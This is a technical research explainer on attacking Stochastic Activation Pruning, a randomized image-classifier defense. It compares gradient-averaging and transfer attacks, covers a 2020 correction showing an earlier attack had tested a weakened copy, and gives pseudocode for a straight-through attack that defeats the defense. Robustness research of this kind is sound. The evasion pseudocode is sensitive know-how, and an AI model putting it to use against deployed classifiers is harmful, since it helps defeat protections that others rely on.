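Dhillon and colleagues noticed that the transfer attack did better. Their explanation was that iterative attacks on SAP are far more expensive and noisier than attacks on the undefended network. The figures support the part about noise. At $\lambda = 1$ the iterative attack takes only one step of size 1, which makes it the same as FGSM. All the attacks at this bound therefore differ only in where the gradient comes from:

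| Source of the gradient at $\lambda = 1$ | Accuracy of SAP-100 |
|---|---|
| SAP-100, 10 draws | 82.0% |
| SAP-100, 100 draws | 78.5% |
| Undefended network | 75.2% |

Going from 10 to 100 draws lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, so the iterative attack used a noticeably poorer gradient than the main experiments did. Yet a single gradient from the undefended network, which needs no averaging, produced a stronger attack than the average of 100 gradients from SAP.

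At $\lambda = 2$, the attack with one step and 100 draws also beat the attack with two steps and 10 draws a step, leaving accuracy at 72.7% compared with 80.2%. A one-step attack beating an iterative one is another sign of masking, though the difference in draws could account for much of the gap.

The direct attack failed because of noise, but the noise does not make SAP more robust. SAP-100 misclassified the examples from the undefended network, which were within the permitted bound.

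### Too few steps

The iterative attack was also weak for a reason unrelated to randomness. Even on the undefended network, where every gradient was exact, it left 31.0% accuracy at $\lambda = 4$. Athalye and colleagues reduced a network with thermometer encoding to 1% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.015$, a slightly smaller bound, and judged it no more robust than a standard network. They used a different architecture and between 100 and 10,000 steps per attack, but the gap in accuracy is so large that the attack on the ResNet-20 probably missed many adversarial examples.

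The step size came from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), who also changed each pixel by 1 per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of $\lambda + 4$ and $1.25\lambda$, which gives five steps at $\lambda = 4$, where Dhillon and colleagues used four. This was a rule of thumb, chosen to let the perturbation reach the edge of the permitted range while keeping the computation manageable. Kurakin and colleagues had 50,000 photographs to process and wanted to find out whether adversarial examples survive being printed and photographed, so they did not need the strongest possible attack.

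With four steps of size 1, a pixel reaches the edge of the range only if it moves the same way every time. A single step in the wrong direction leaves it 2 away from its original value instead of 4. The attack can therefore do little to correct a wrong step when the gradient changes along the way.

Noisy gradients make this worse. Suppose the attacker's estimate gives the right direction for a pixel 60% of the time, independently at each step. After four steps of size 1, the pixel has moved an average of 0.8 in the right direction. A single step of size 4 gives the same average, so splitting the movement into four does not reduce the effect of the noise. After 100 steps, with clipping at the bound, the average would be about 2.2, because the right steps outnumber the wrong ones and push most pixels towards the correct edge. An iterative attack can make up for a poor gradient estimate, but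 only if it has many more steps than it needs to cross the range once.

Later work on another defense shows how much such settings can matter. Tramèr and colleagues examined an ensemble of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with a reported accuracy of 48% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the 250-step attack three times for each image left 7%. Better settings for the usual attack removed most of the original robustness, though reaching 0% required a different type of attack.

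Computing time is not a convincing reason for stopping at four steps. At $\lambda = 4$, the iterative attack on SAP-100 used four steps of 10 draws, or 40 backward passes per image. The ordinary one-step attack used 100, and the largest one-step attack used 1,000. At the speed Dhillon and colleagues reported, the iterative attack took about 13 minutes for each batch of 512 images, and the largest one-step attack took about six hours. In those six hours, the iterative attack could have run 100 steps with 10 draws each.

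Athalye and colleagues also reject the computation time of an attack as a measure of robustness. If attacks on two defenses succeed equally often, but one takes a second and the other takes ten, they consider the defense that takes longer to attack no more robust. An attacker could avoid the extra computation of attacking SAP anyway, because the more successful adversarial examples were generated on the undefended network, which needed only one backward pass per step.

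## The first attack: averaging gradients over pruning draws

Athalye and colleagues tested SAP and eight other defenses from the same 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, they reported defeating six completely, including SAP. They attributed SAP's apparent robustness to its random gradients, though they also had to handle gradients that grew too large to use.

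### The attack step by step

Athalye and colleagues wrote their own version of each defense. Their standard network for CIFAR-10 was a wide ResNet with 95% accuracy on unaltered images, while Dhillon and colleagues had used a ResNet-20 with 89.8%. They attacked every image in the test set and counted any wrong class as a success.

The attack on SAP is PGD with gradient averaging. Each step moves the image along the sum of $k$ gradients, each from a new pruning draw:

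$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Here $f_{r_i}$ is the network under the $i$-th pruning draw. Dividing the sum by $k$ would give the average, which points in the same direction. Athalye and colleagues found that $k = 10$ gave useful gradients.

Athalye and colleagues don't give the number of steps for their attack on SAP. Across all their attacks, they used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each needed to converge. With 100 steps, the attack on SAP would compute 1,000 gradients per image, compared with 40 in the iterative attack that Dhillon and colleagues ran at $\lambda = 4$.

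Making new draws at every step matters. Another of the nine defenses resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros before classifying it. Its creators had attacked it with a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the altered images had been overfitted to the fixed set, so they fooled the network under those patterns but not under others. When they sampled new patterns at each step, accuracy fell to 0%.

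Their short account of SAP leaves out the sample count. They write that they tried various levels of pruning and found similar robustness at all of them, so their results may not be for SAP-100 specifically. They also say that SAP drops units with probability proportional to their magnitude, whereas SAP samples the units to keep in this way. This may just be loose wording.

### Gradients that exploded

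Athalye and colleagues traced the exploding gradients to division by numbers very close to zero. They don't say where in SAP this division happens, but the likely place is the rescaling step, which divides each surviving activation $h$ by its survival probability $q$. Since $q$ itself depends on $h$, the derivative has two terms:

$$\frac{d}{dh}\left(\frac{h}{q}\right) = \frac{1}{q} - \frac{h}{q^2}\frac{dq}{dh}$$

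If a layer's activations add up to 8, the sample count is 5 and one activation is 0.01, the first term is about 160.4 and the second about 159.8, so the derivative is only 0.6. For smaller activations, both terms grow without limit while their difference stays near 0.6. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers can leave mostly rounding error. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, if a unit's chance per draw is below about 3 in 100 million, subtracting it from 1 gives exactly 1. The computed survival probability is then zero, and the program divides by zero.

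Such errors are especially harmful in an attack that adds up gradients. If one draw gives a pixel a false gradient of $+160$ and the other nine correctly give $-1$, the sum has the wrong sign.

Athalye and colleagues resolved the problem "by clipping gradients or through stable numerical techniques". Clipping caps the size of each gradient, so no single draw can dominate the average. But it can distort the average when the large values are genuine. If a pixel's gradient is $+4$ in 40% of draws and $-1$ in the rest, its average is $+1$. Clipping every gradient to between $-1$ and $+1$ changes the average to $-0.2$, so the attacker moves the pixel the wrong way. Rewriting the calculation so that it stays accurate for small activations avoids this risk.

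### Ten wrong answers out of ten

With these changes, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% at $\varepsilon = 0.015$, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and to 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. The smaller bound is close to $\lambda = 4$, where Dhillon and colleagues had measured 76.7% accuracy under their own iterative attack and 50.8% on adversarial examples from the undefended network.

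A random classifier can give different answers for the same image, so an attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as a success. If a single wrong answer is enough, chance errors can inflate the rate, especially when an iterative attack checks the network's answer after every step and stops at the first error. An image that SAP classifies correctly in 95% of passes would still produce at least one error in 100 checks about 99% of the time, and the attack would be counted as successful.

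Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter criterion at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. They ran SAP ten times on each altered image and counted the attack as successful only if all ten answers were wrong. One correct answer was enough for the image to count as correctly classified. If each pass is wrong with probability $e$, the image meets this criterion with probability $e^{10}$:

| Chance of an error in one pass | Chance of ten errors in ten passes |
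|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy was still below 10%, so the network misclassified more than 90% of the images in all ten passes. The chance of misclassifying an image in one pass is at least the chance of misclassifying it in all ten, so a defender who classified each image with one new draw would also have been right less than about 10% of the time.

The criterion of ten errors in a row does not quite match SAP as Dhillon and colleagues used it, because they averaged the outputs of several passes. Fooling the averaged classifier should be easier in most cases. An image that SAP misclassifies in 80% of passes meets the criterion only about 11% of the time, but the average of many passes would usually be wrong.

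The averaged classifier can also be right when every pass is wrong. Suppose the true class is cat, and every pass gives it a probability of 0.4. Half of the passes give the remaining 0.6 to dog and half give it to truck, so every pass is wrong. The average gives cat 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each, so the averaged classifier picks cat. Athalye and colleagues don't mention prediction averaging in their account of SAP, and they don't report how often the wrong passes agreed on a class.

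### Why averaging should help

Suppose the gradient for one pixel varies between pruning draws with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, following a normal distribution. The attacker wants the sign of the mean. An average of $n$ draws has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$, so its sign is right with probability

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{3}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also shows the expected rise in loss per unit of change in the pixel, using the straight-line approximation. One column gives the rise on the same draws the attacker used to choose the direction, and the other gives it on new draws.

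| Draws averaged | Chance of the right sign | Rise on the same draws | Rise on new draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2.53 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 85% | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 99.96% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a single draw, the attack appears almost ten times as effective on that draw as on a new one, because the attacker is mostly following the draw's noise. With 100 draws, the difference disappears. An attacker who measures success on the same draws used to build the attack will therefore overestimate its effectiveness, and the overestimate is largest when the attack is weakest.

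*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) studies this mismatch in networks that average their predictions over several random passes. The attacker computes an adversarial example from one set of random samples, and the defender classifies it with another. Däubener and Fischer derive a sufficient condition for the prediction to withstand a given attack of this kind, and use it to explain the well-known observation that attacks become stronger when the attacker draws more samples.

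The number of draws an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise. For a pixel with a mean gradient of 0.1 and the same standard deviation of 3, reaching 85% takes 1,000 draws instead of 10. But getting such a pixel wrong does little harm to the attack, because the pixel has only a tenth of the effect on the loss. Ten draws can therefore be enough for a useful attack, even if the results for many of the weaker pixels are barely better than chance.

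Each step uses new draws, so errors also partly cancel between steps. An attack with 100 small steps and 10 draws per step can therefore do much better than one would expect from the 85% in the table.

All of this assumes that the errors are random. If the same error appears in every draw, averaging does not remove it, and 1,000 draws only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. The normal distribution is also an assumption made for convenience. If a few of SAP's draws produce enormous gradients, the average converges much more slowly than in the table.

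Gradient noise alone cannot explain why the two iterative attacks on SAP gave such different results, because both averaged 10 draws per step. Dhillon and colleagues measured 76.7% accuracy at nearly the same bound where Athalye and colleagues measured 9%. The difference must come from something else, such as the number of steps, the treatment of exploding gradients, the network, or each group's implementation of SAP.

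### Averaging losses or outputs

An attacker can average over pruning draws in two ways, which can give different gradient directions. Dhillon and colleagues computed the loss for each draw and averaged the gradients of those losses, which raises the expected loss of a single pass. An attacker could instead average the network's outputs and take the gradient of the loss of that average, which raises the loss of a classifier that averages its predictions over draws.

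For the usual classification loss, $L = -\log f$, where $f$ is the probability the network gives the correct class, the two gradients are

$$\mathbb{E}_r[\nabla L] = -\mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{\nabla f_r}{f_r}\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla L(\mathbb{E}_r[f_r]) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}_r[\nabla f_r]}{\mathbb{E}_r[f_r]}$$

The first divides each draw's gradient by the probability that draw gives the correct class, so draws that already give it a low probability receive extra weight. The second weights every draw equally.

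Consider one pixel and two equally likely draws:

| | Probability of the correct class | Its gradient | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw A | 0.90 | +0.20 | −0.22 |
| Draw B | 0.05 | −0.05 | +1.00 |
| Average of the two | 0.475 | +0.075 | +0.39 |

An attacker who averages the loss gradients gets $+0.39$ and increases the pixel. This makes draw B more wrong, but draw B already misclassified the image. The loss of the averaged output has a gradient of $-0.075/0.475 = -0.16$, so an attacker who uses it decreases the pixel. Decreasing the pixel works better against a defender who averages predictions, because it lowers the average probability of the correct class.

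The expected loss can also make an attack on an averaged classifier look more successful than it is. If an attacker pushes the correct class's probability down to one in a million in draw B and leaves it at 0.90 in draw A, the expected loss rises to about 7. The averaged output still gives the correct class a probability of 0.45, for a loss of only 0.8, and the classifier may well still label the image correctly. The two methods nearly agree when all the draws give similar probabilities, so the choice matters most for images on which the pruned networks disagree.

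Athalye and colleagues do not make clear which method they used. Their formula for SAP sums the gradients of $f$, which they define elsewhere as the network's output probabilities, and their general description of gradient averaging also takes the expectation of the output. If $f$ means the probability of the correct class, the negative of that sum has the same signs as the gradient of the averaged output's loss, because the denominator is positive and the same for every pixel. But in their notation $f$ is a list of ten probabilities, so the formula must be shorthand. They also describe their attacks in general as maximizing the classification loss, which would fit either method.

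### The claim about single-step attacks

The published SAP paper contains an iterative attack, although Athalye and colleagues stated that it had tested the defense only with single steps. Its main attack averaged gradients over 100 draws, so their further objection, that a gradient from one sample of the randomness is ineffective against a randomized network, does not apply to that attack.

Timing may explain part of the mismatch. The attack paper first came out at the beginning of February 2018, about a month before Dhillon and colleagues posted the version of their paper with the iterative attack. They may have added that test after the attackers had read an earlier version. This would not explain why the statement remained in the attack paper's revision of July 31, almost five months after Dhillon and colleagues posted theirs.

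Gradient averaging was therefore already a known way to attack SAP when, in 2018, Athalye and colleagues combined it with a much longer iterative attack and a fix for the exploding gradients.

### How the attackers checked their work

In the slides for a 2018 conference talk, under the heading "Did we get it right?", Athalye and colleagues said that they had reproduced the original claims using the weaker attacks from the defense papers, and that they had shown their results to the researchers who wrote those papers. They conceded that they might still be wrong and noted that their code was public.

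If a re-implemented defense scores much lower than the original under the same weak attack, the copy is probably faulty. But matching one figure does not show that the copy is faithful in every respect, particularly if it uses a different network. For a version of thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues report that they reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy before reducing it to 20%. They report no such figure for SAP, nor their copy's accuracy on unaltered images, so readers of the paper could not compare the copy with the original.

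Showing the results to a defense's authors can also catch mistakes, but authors who see only an accuracy of 0% have little reason to suspect the copy rather than the defense. Someone has to read the code to find a fault in the copy. A single successful attack is enough to defeat a defense, but only if it ran against the defense itself. Dhillon and Carlini later found that this attack had run against a weakened copy.

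## The 2020 correction: the first attack had tested a weakened copy

Dhillon and Carlini traced the fault to the way the attackers' copy made predictions: it classified each image from a single pass instead of averaging several. Without averaging, the attackers had to set the sample count to $r = 2m$ instead of the prescribed $r = m$ to keep accuracy on ordinary images near 83%, the level in the SAP paper. The larger sample count also removed much of the randomness that an attack has to overcome. The corrected version goes back to $r = m$ and averages 100 passes for each prediction.

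### How much noise the copy lost

Pruning gives each unit a variance of $h^2(1-q)/q$, where $h$ is the activation and $q$ is the survival probability. For the five-unit layer with activations 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the prescribed sample count is 5, while the copy's rule would give 10.

| Activation | Variance at $r = 5$ | Variance at $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.36 |
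| 1 | 1.05 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole layer | about 3.9 | about 1.0 |

In a layer invented for illustration, doubling the sample count removes about three quarters of the noise. The figures do not come from Dhillon and Carlini.

In a wide layer, a unit of average magnitude is pruned in about 37% of passes at $r = m$ and 14% at $r = 2m$. For a unit with three times the average magnitude, the rate falls from 5% to about 0.2%. Very weak units are still pruned in most passes at $r = 2m$, but those that survive are scaled up half as much as at $r = m$.

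Averaging predictions and raising the sample count both make the defense more accurate on ordinary images, but only raising the sample count also helps an attacker. Averaging 100 passes makes the prediction less noisy but leaves the gradient of each pass as noisy as before. A higher sample count makes both less noisy, because a unit that SAP sets to zero also passes no gradient back. The attackers had used a higher sample count in place of averaging, and so tested a weaker defense.

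### Separate coin tosses for each unit

Dhillon and Carlini found a second difference, which did not affect the results. SAP makes $r$ draws for the whole layer and keeps every unit drawn at least once. The copy instead kept each unit independently with probability $q$.

Each unit has the same chance of surviving under both methods and the same value if it does, so its mean and variance are also the same. The methods differ only in how often units survive together. With a fixed number of shared draws, a draw that goes to one unit cannot go to another, so two units survive together slightly less often. In the five-unit layer, both units at 1 survive in 21% of passes with shared draws and 24% with separate decisions. In a layer of 1,000 equally active units with $r = m$, the gap for any pair is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

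### The 2018 attack on the corrected defense

Dhillon and Carlini reran the 2018 attack on the corrected defense. At $\varepsilon = 0.031$, the attack's targeted success rate stayed below 50% even after more than 10,000 iterations. Athalye and colleagues had used at most 10,000 iterations for any of their attacks, so the low success rate is unlikely to be due to too few iterations.

This is a targeted success rate, so it is hard to compare with the 0% accuracy from 2018, and the corrected defense may not have kept more than 50% accuracy. But a working attack should succeed far more often. Against the defense that randomly resizes and pads images, Athalye and colleagues reached 100% targeted success at the same bound, counting an image as a success only if the network got it wrong in all ten trials.

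### Why averaging gradients was not enough

If noise in a single layer were the only obstacle, the attack would need four times as many draws to offset four times the variance, or 40 per step instead of 10. It would be slower but no less effective.

The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, a 2022 paper, describes the 2018 attack on SAP as 500 steps with 10 draws each. It also reports that the attack still fooled the network on every image when repeated with a single draw per step. This test used the pruning setting of Athalye and colleagues, so it was almost certainly run on the weakened copy. Gradient averaging, supposedly what defeated SAP, was therefore unnecessary against the copy. In the five-unit layer, one draw at $r = 10$ is noisier than the average of ten draws at $r = 5$, so the noise in one layer cannot explain why the attack failed on the corrected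 defense.

One possible reason is that noise compounds from layer to layer. Consider the part of the gradient that travels back through one particular unit in each of $L$ layers. If every unit survives with probability $q$, SAP multiplies this contribution by $1/q$ at each layer, but blocks it completely if any of the units is missing. Treating $q$ as fixed and the layers as independent, its variance relative to its squared mean is

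$$\frac{1}{q^L} - 1$$

For units of average magnitude in wide layers, this gives:

| Layers | Relative variance at $r = m$ | Relative variance at $r = 2m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 97 | 3.3 |

After ten layers, the prescribed setting is about 30 times as noisy as the copy's. Averaging ten draws reduces the noise from 97 to 9.7, still about three times that of a single draw from the copy. These figures overstate the noise, because a real gradient combines a huge number of such paths and the strongest units are rarely pruned, but they show how a modest change in the sample count could have a large effect in a deep network.

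Another possible reason is a systematic error that more draws would not remove. Gradient averaging assumes that the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average. This holds when the random choices come from a fixed distribution, as with random resizing, but in SAP the distribution depends on the image.

If an activation rises slightly, the unit survives more often, but SAP scales it up by less when it does. Together, the two effects make the expected value rise by exactly as much as the activation, so the correct slope is 1. But the gradient of a single pass takes the surviving units as given. It includes the smaller scaling factor and leaves out the better odds of survival. Averaged over many draws, the slope becomes

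$$1 - \frac{h}{q}\frac{dq}{dh}$$

In the five-unit layer, the averages are as follows:

| Activation | Correct slope | Average slope at $r = 5$ | Average slope at $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

If the attack's code differentiates through the survival probabilities, its gradient gives too little weight to weaker units, and the error is larger at the prescribed sample count than at the weakened copy's. If the code treats the probabilities as constants, the average slope is 1 and this error does not occur. The attack's failure alone does not show how much of it came from noise and how much, if any, from this error.

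### How the error could have come to light sooner

The copy reached the published accuracy only with twice the published sample count. Dhillon and Carlini acknowledge that this should have revealed the mistake. When a copy needs a different setting to match the original's accuracy, some other part of it probably differs too, and adjusting the setting hides the discrepancy without fixing its cause.

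At the time, a different sample count could have seemed reasonable if the copy ran on a different network from the original. Athalye and colleagues had also found similar robustness at several levels of pruning, which made the exact level look unimportant. But without prediction averaging, heavier pruning causes more errors of its own, and these may have offset any drop in the attack's success, leaving measured accuracy about the same.

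The SAP paper's brief mention of averaging was also easy to miss. Dhillon and colleagues had linked to sample code, but Athalye and colleagues did not count SAP among the four defenses with complete source code available. They thanked researchers behind five of the other defenses for discussing their methods, but nobody from the SAP paper. Dhillon and colleagues might have mentioned the averaging in such a discussion.

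Athalye and colleagues published their copy of each defense along with the attack on it. Because the original SAP code was also available, researchers could compare the two versions line by line. The correction appeared in October 2020, more than two years after the attack. In a footnote, Carlini takes sole responsibility for the error.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a mistake that weakened the attack instead of the defense. The original evaluation of Sabre, a defense that processes images before classifying them, used backward-pass replacement. Sabre's processing was already differentiable, so the replacement swapped a useful gradient for a worse one. Removing it, which took a one-line change to the published code, cut accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to below 5% at a bound of 0.3. Running the attack for 100 iterations instead of 7 reduced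 this to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the same fix cut accuracy to 0% at a bound of $8/255$.

### What changes in the 2018 account

The accuracy figures that Athalye and colleagues gave for SAP apply only to the weakened copy, including the figure below 10% under the stricter criterion of ten wrong answers in a row. Running the copy ten times checked that the errors were not due to chance, but it could not detect that the copy was wrong. The finding that different levels of pruning give similar robustness also no longer supports any conclusion about SAP as originally specified.

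The correction also undermines the explanation that SAP's only protection was random gradients, which an attacker could overcome by averaging ten draws. Averaging did not overcome them in the corrected defense. Averaging remains sound for defenses such as random resizing, where the image does not affect the random choices.

The broader diagnosis of gradient masking still holds, and the failed attack adds to the evidence for it. Adversarial examples from the undefended network fooled the corrected defense more often than the direct attack did, just as they had in the SAP paper. Dhillon and Carlini went on to reduce SAP's accuracy to 0.1% with a different attack, so Athalye and colleagues were right to call SAP broken, although their experiment had not shown it. The correction does not concern the other eight defenses they tested.

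### The uncorrected result in later work

Some later publications still repeat the 2018 account. *What's in the box?!* (2021), which appeared about four months after the correction, lists SAP with other randomized defenses and states that attackers later circumvented most of them by averaging gradients to deal with the randomness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints the 2018 table, which gives SAP 0% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, without the correction. Readers who conclude from either work that SAP is ineffective will be right, but a researcher who relies on either one to attack a similar defense could choose a method that fails.

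The 2022 experiment with one draw per step has a more serious problem, because it builds on the weakened copy. The paper presents SAP and four other earlier defenses as evidence that most such defenses have too little randomness to require gradient averaging, and its description of SAP does not mention the correction. The result shows that the copy had too little randomness, as expected after doubling the sample count, but it is little evidence about SAP with the prescribed settings.

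## The repaired attack: taking gradients from the undefended network

After the 2018 attack failed on the corrected defense, Dhillon and Carlini generated adversarial examples on the undefended network and tested them on SAP. SAP classified 70% of these images as the wrong class the attacker had chosen, while the direct attack's success rate had stayed below 50%. SAP therefore classified at most 30% of the images correctly.

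As in the original paper, the transfer attack beat the direct one, which suggested gradient masking. It also suggested that the undefended network could supply better gradients, since adversarial examples made with them could fool SAP even when the attacker never ran it.

### Pruning on the way forward only

Dhillon and Carlini then kept pruning in the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass. This is a form of backward-pass replacement, with the undefended layer substituting for the pruned one. The attack reduced SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images to 0.1% (±0.05) at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. SAP misclassifies only about 17% of unaltered images, so the attack caused most of the errors.

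In pseudocode, with an average over $n$ pruning draws at each step, the attack looks like this:

```
given: image x, label y, bound ε, step size α, steps T, draws n
x' ← x
repeat T times:
    g ← 0
    repeat n times:
        run x' forward through SAP with new random pruning
        compute the loss from SAP's output and y
        run backward, skipping every pruning and rescaling step
        add the gradient for x' to g
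    x' ← x' + α · sign(g)
    clip x' to within ε of x and to valid pixel values
return x'
```

An ordinary backward pass through the pruning step multiplies the gradient of each surviving unit by its rescaling factor and sets the gradient of each pruned unit to 0. The repaired attack passes every gradient through this step unchanged. For example, if the gradient arriving at a pruned unit is 1, the ordinary backward pass changes it to 0, while the repaired attack leaves it at 1.

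With $h$ for the activation and $\hat h$ for its pruned and rescaled value, one line of code per layer is enough:

$$\tilde h = h + \mathrm{stopgrad}(\hat h - h)$$

The stopgrad function returns its input, but the software treats the result as a constant when it computes derivatives. In the forward pass, the two copies of $h$ cancel and the layer outputs $\hat h$. In the backward pass, only the first $h$ contributes, with a derivative of 1. The general technique is called the straight-through estimator. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the same construction to simulate reactions that happen at random, keeping the sampled event in the forward pass and taking derivatives through a smooth approximation.

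Dhillon and Carlini don't state the number of draws per step, the number or size of the steps, or whether the attack aimed at a chosen class. The pseudocode is for an attack that succeeds with any wrong class. For a targeted attack, $y$ would be the chosen class and the attacker would subtract the step instead of adding it. Without the number of draws, readers can't tell from the erratum whether the repaired attack needs averaging, or how much computation it takes compared with the 2018 attack, which used ten draws per step.

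They also leave open how the backward pass handles ReLU. ReLU blocks the gradient of any unit whose input was negative, and pruning in one layer can change which inputs are negative in the next. With the stopgrad line, the pattern of blocked units comes from the pruned run, so it varies between draws. An attacker could instead run the undefended network separately and send the error in SAP's output back through that run. The pattern would be the same in every draw, and only the output error would be random.

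### Why the forward pass still matters

The transfer attack also used gradients from the undefended network, but it never ran SAP. For the usual classification loss, the backward pass starts from the network's output probabilities minus the label the attacker is working with. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a cat classified as a truck, and has already altered it enough to fool the undefended network but not SAP:

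| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network's output | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Starting error | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| SAP's output | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Starting error | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.70 |

The attack pushes equally hard against cat and dog when it starts from the undefended network's output, but six times as hard against cat when it starts from SAP's output, where cat is still the top class. An attack that stops once it has fooled the undefended network would stop at this point, while SAP still classifies the input as cat.

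In 2018, Athalye and colleagues compared using a substitute in both the forward and backward passes with using it only in the backward pass. Using it in both was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, which cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it. Making adversarial examples for SAP on the undefended network is equivalent to using a substitute in both passes, because it removes pruning from both.

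### What the averaged gradient leaves out

Averaging could have failed because of a systematic error in the gradient or because of noise. The derivation below, which is not from Dhillon or Carlini, works through both explanations and why the repaired attack could avoid both problems.

The systematic error arises because gradient averaging takes the derivative inside the expectation even though SAP's random choices depend on the image. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) states that exchanging the derivative and the expectation requires the output to be a continuous function of the input when the underlying random numbers are fixed.

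Random resizing and padding meet this condition, because once the size and padding are fixed, a small change to a pixel makes only a small change to the resized image. In SAP, the set of surviving units can still change after the random numbers are fixed. Suppose a unit survives whenever a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 falls below its survival probability $q$. Since $q$ rises with the activation $h$, the unit's output jumps from 0 to $h/q$ when $q$ passes $u$. The gradient from a single draw does not capture this jump, because it measures only the slope on one side.

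On average, these jumps add $hq'/q$ to the slope, where $q'$ is the derivative of $q$ with respect to $h$. This is the amount by which the averaged slope falls short of the correct value of 1.

For the whole network, let $d$ be a pruning draw and $P(d \mid x)$ its probability given the image. The full gradient is

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_d\big[L(f_d(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_d\big[\nabla_x L(f_d(x), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_d\big[L(f_d(x), y)\, \nabla_x \log P(d \mid x)\big]$$

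The derivative of the log-probability in the last term is the score function, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes estimators based on it. An attacker could estimate this term from the same draws and add it to the averaged gradient. But the term multiplies each score by the whole network's loss, so random pruning in any layer adds noise to the estimate.

Dhillon and colleagues leave out the same term when they derive the best one-step attack on SAP. They move the derivative inside the expectation and state that the result holds for any random policy over the network's parameters. It holds if the policy does not depend on the image, but SAP's sampling probabilities depend on the image through the activations. So even with unlimited random draws, the one-step attack in their experiments was not necessarily the best.

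### How large the error can be

If the attack's code differentiates through the survival probabilities, the size of the error depends on how the rest of the layer changes. The average slopes given earlier for the five-unit layer, such as 0.34 for an activation of 1 at $r = 5$, apply when one unit rises alone, which also raises the layer's total. If the other units fall just enough to keep the total constant, the average slopes are lower:

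| Activation | Correct slope | Average slope at $r = 5$ | Average slope at $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

If every activation rises by the same percentage, the sampling probabilities stay the same, so the averaged gradient is correct for changes in the layer's overall strength. But it understates the effect of shifting activation from some units to others.

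The error can also change the sign of a gradient, because each unit's odds depend on the activations of all the others. Suppose the loss changes in a straight line with the layer's outputs, at the rates in the second column below. At $r = 5$, an attacker who averages over very many draws would get the rates in the third column:

| Activation | Correct gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
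| 2 | −1.00 | −0.64 |
| 1 | +0.50 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.16 |

The third unit's gradient has the wrong sign, and the fourth unit has a nonzero gradient even though it doesn't affect the loss.

### Constant survival probabilities and noise

Code that treats the survival probabilities as constants avoids this error within one layer. It leaves out both the increase in a unit's odds of survival and the decrease in its rescaling factor, and the two omissions cancel. The slope is $1/q$ for a surviving unit and 0 for a pruned unit.

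The drawback is noise, especially from weak units. In a layer with activations 4, 2, 1.99, 0.01 and 0, the unit at 0.01 survives about once in 160 passes, and its slope is then about 160. If an attacker averages the gradient over ten passes, the unit gets no gradient about 94% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, its gradient is about 16 times too large.

For an activation of 1 in the original five-unit layer, the next table gives the typical error in the slope (the root mean square) at $r = 5$, with the other activations held fixed:

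| Draws averaged | Code differentiates $q$ | Code treats $q$ as constant | No pruning in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0 |

With a single draw, the biased gradient is more accurate because differentiating $q$ reduces the slope of surviving units, which reduces the noise. With ten draws, treating $q$ as constant is more accurate, and its advantage grows with more draws.

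Athalye and colleagues don't say in their paper which approach their code took. The exploding gradients they reported could come from the huge slopes of rare survivors or from the rounding errors described earlier, so they fit either approach. The difference matters for explaining why the attack failed, because more draws would reduce only the noise. Rerunning the attack on the corrected defense with 10, 100 and 1,000 draws per step would help separate the two explanations.

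### Why the undefended layer is a good substitute

Without pruning in the backward pass, the slope through one layer is 1 in every draw, so it has neither the systematic error nor the noise. A slope of 1 is correct because SAP's rescaling keeps each unit's expected value at $h$. This rescaling let Dhillon and colleagues add SAP to a trained network without retraining, and it also makes the undefended layer an accurate substitute for the pruned one.

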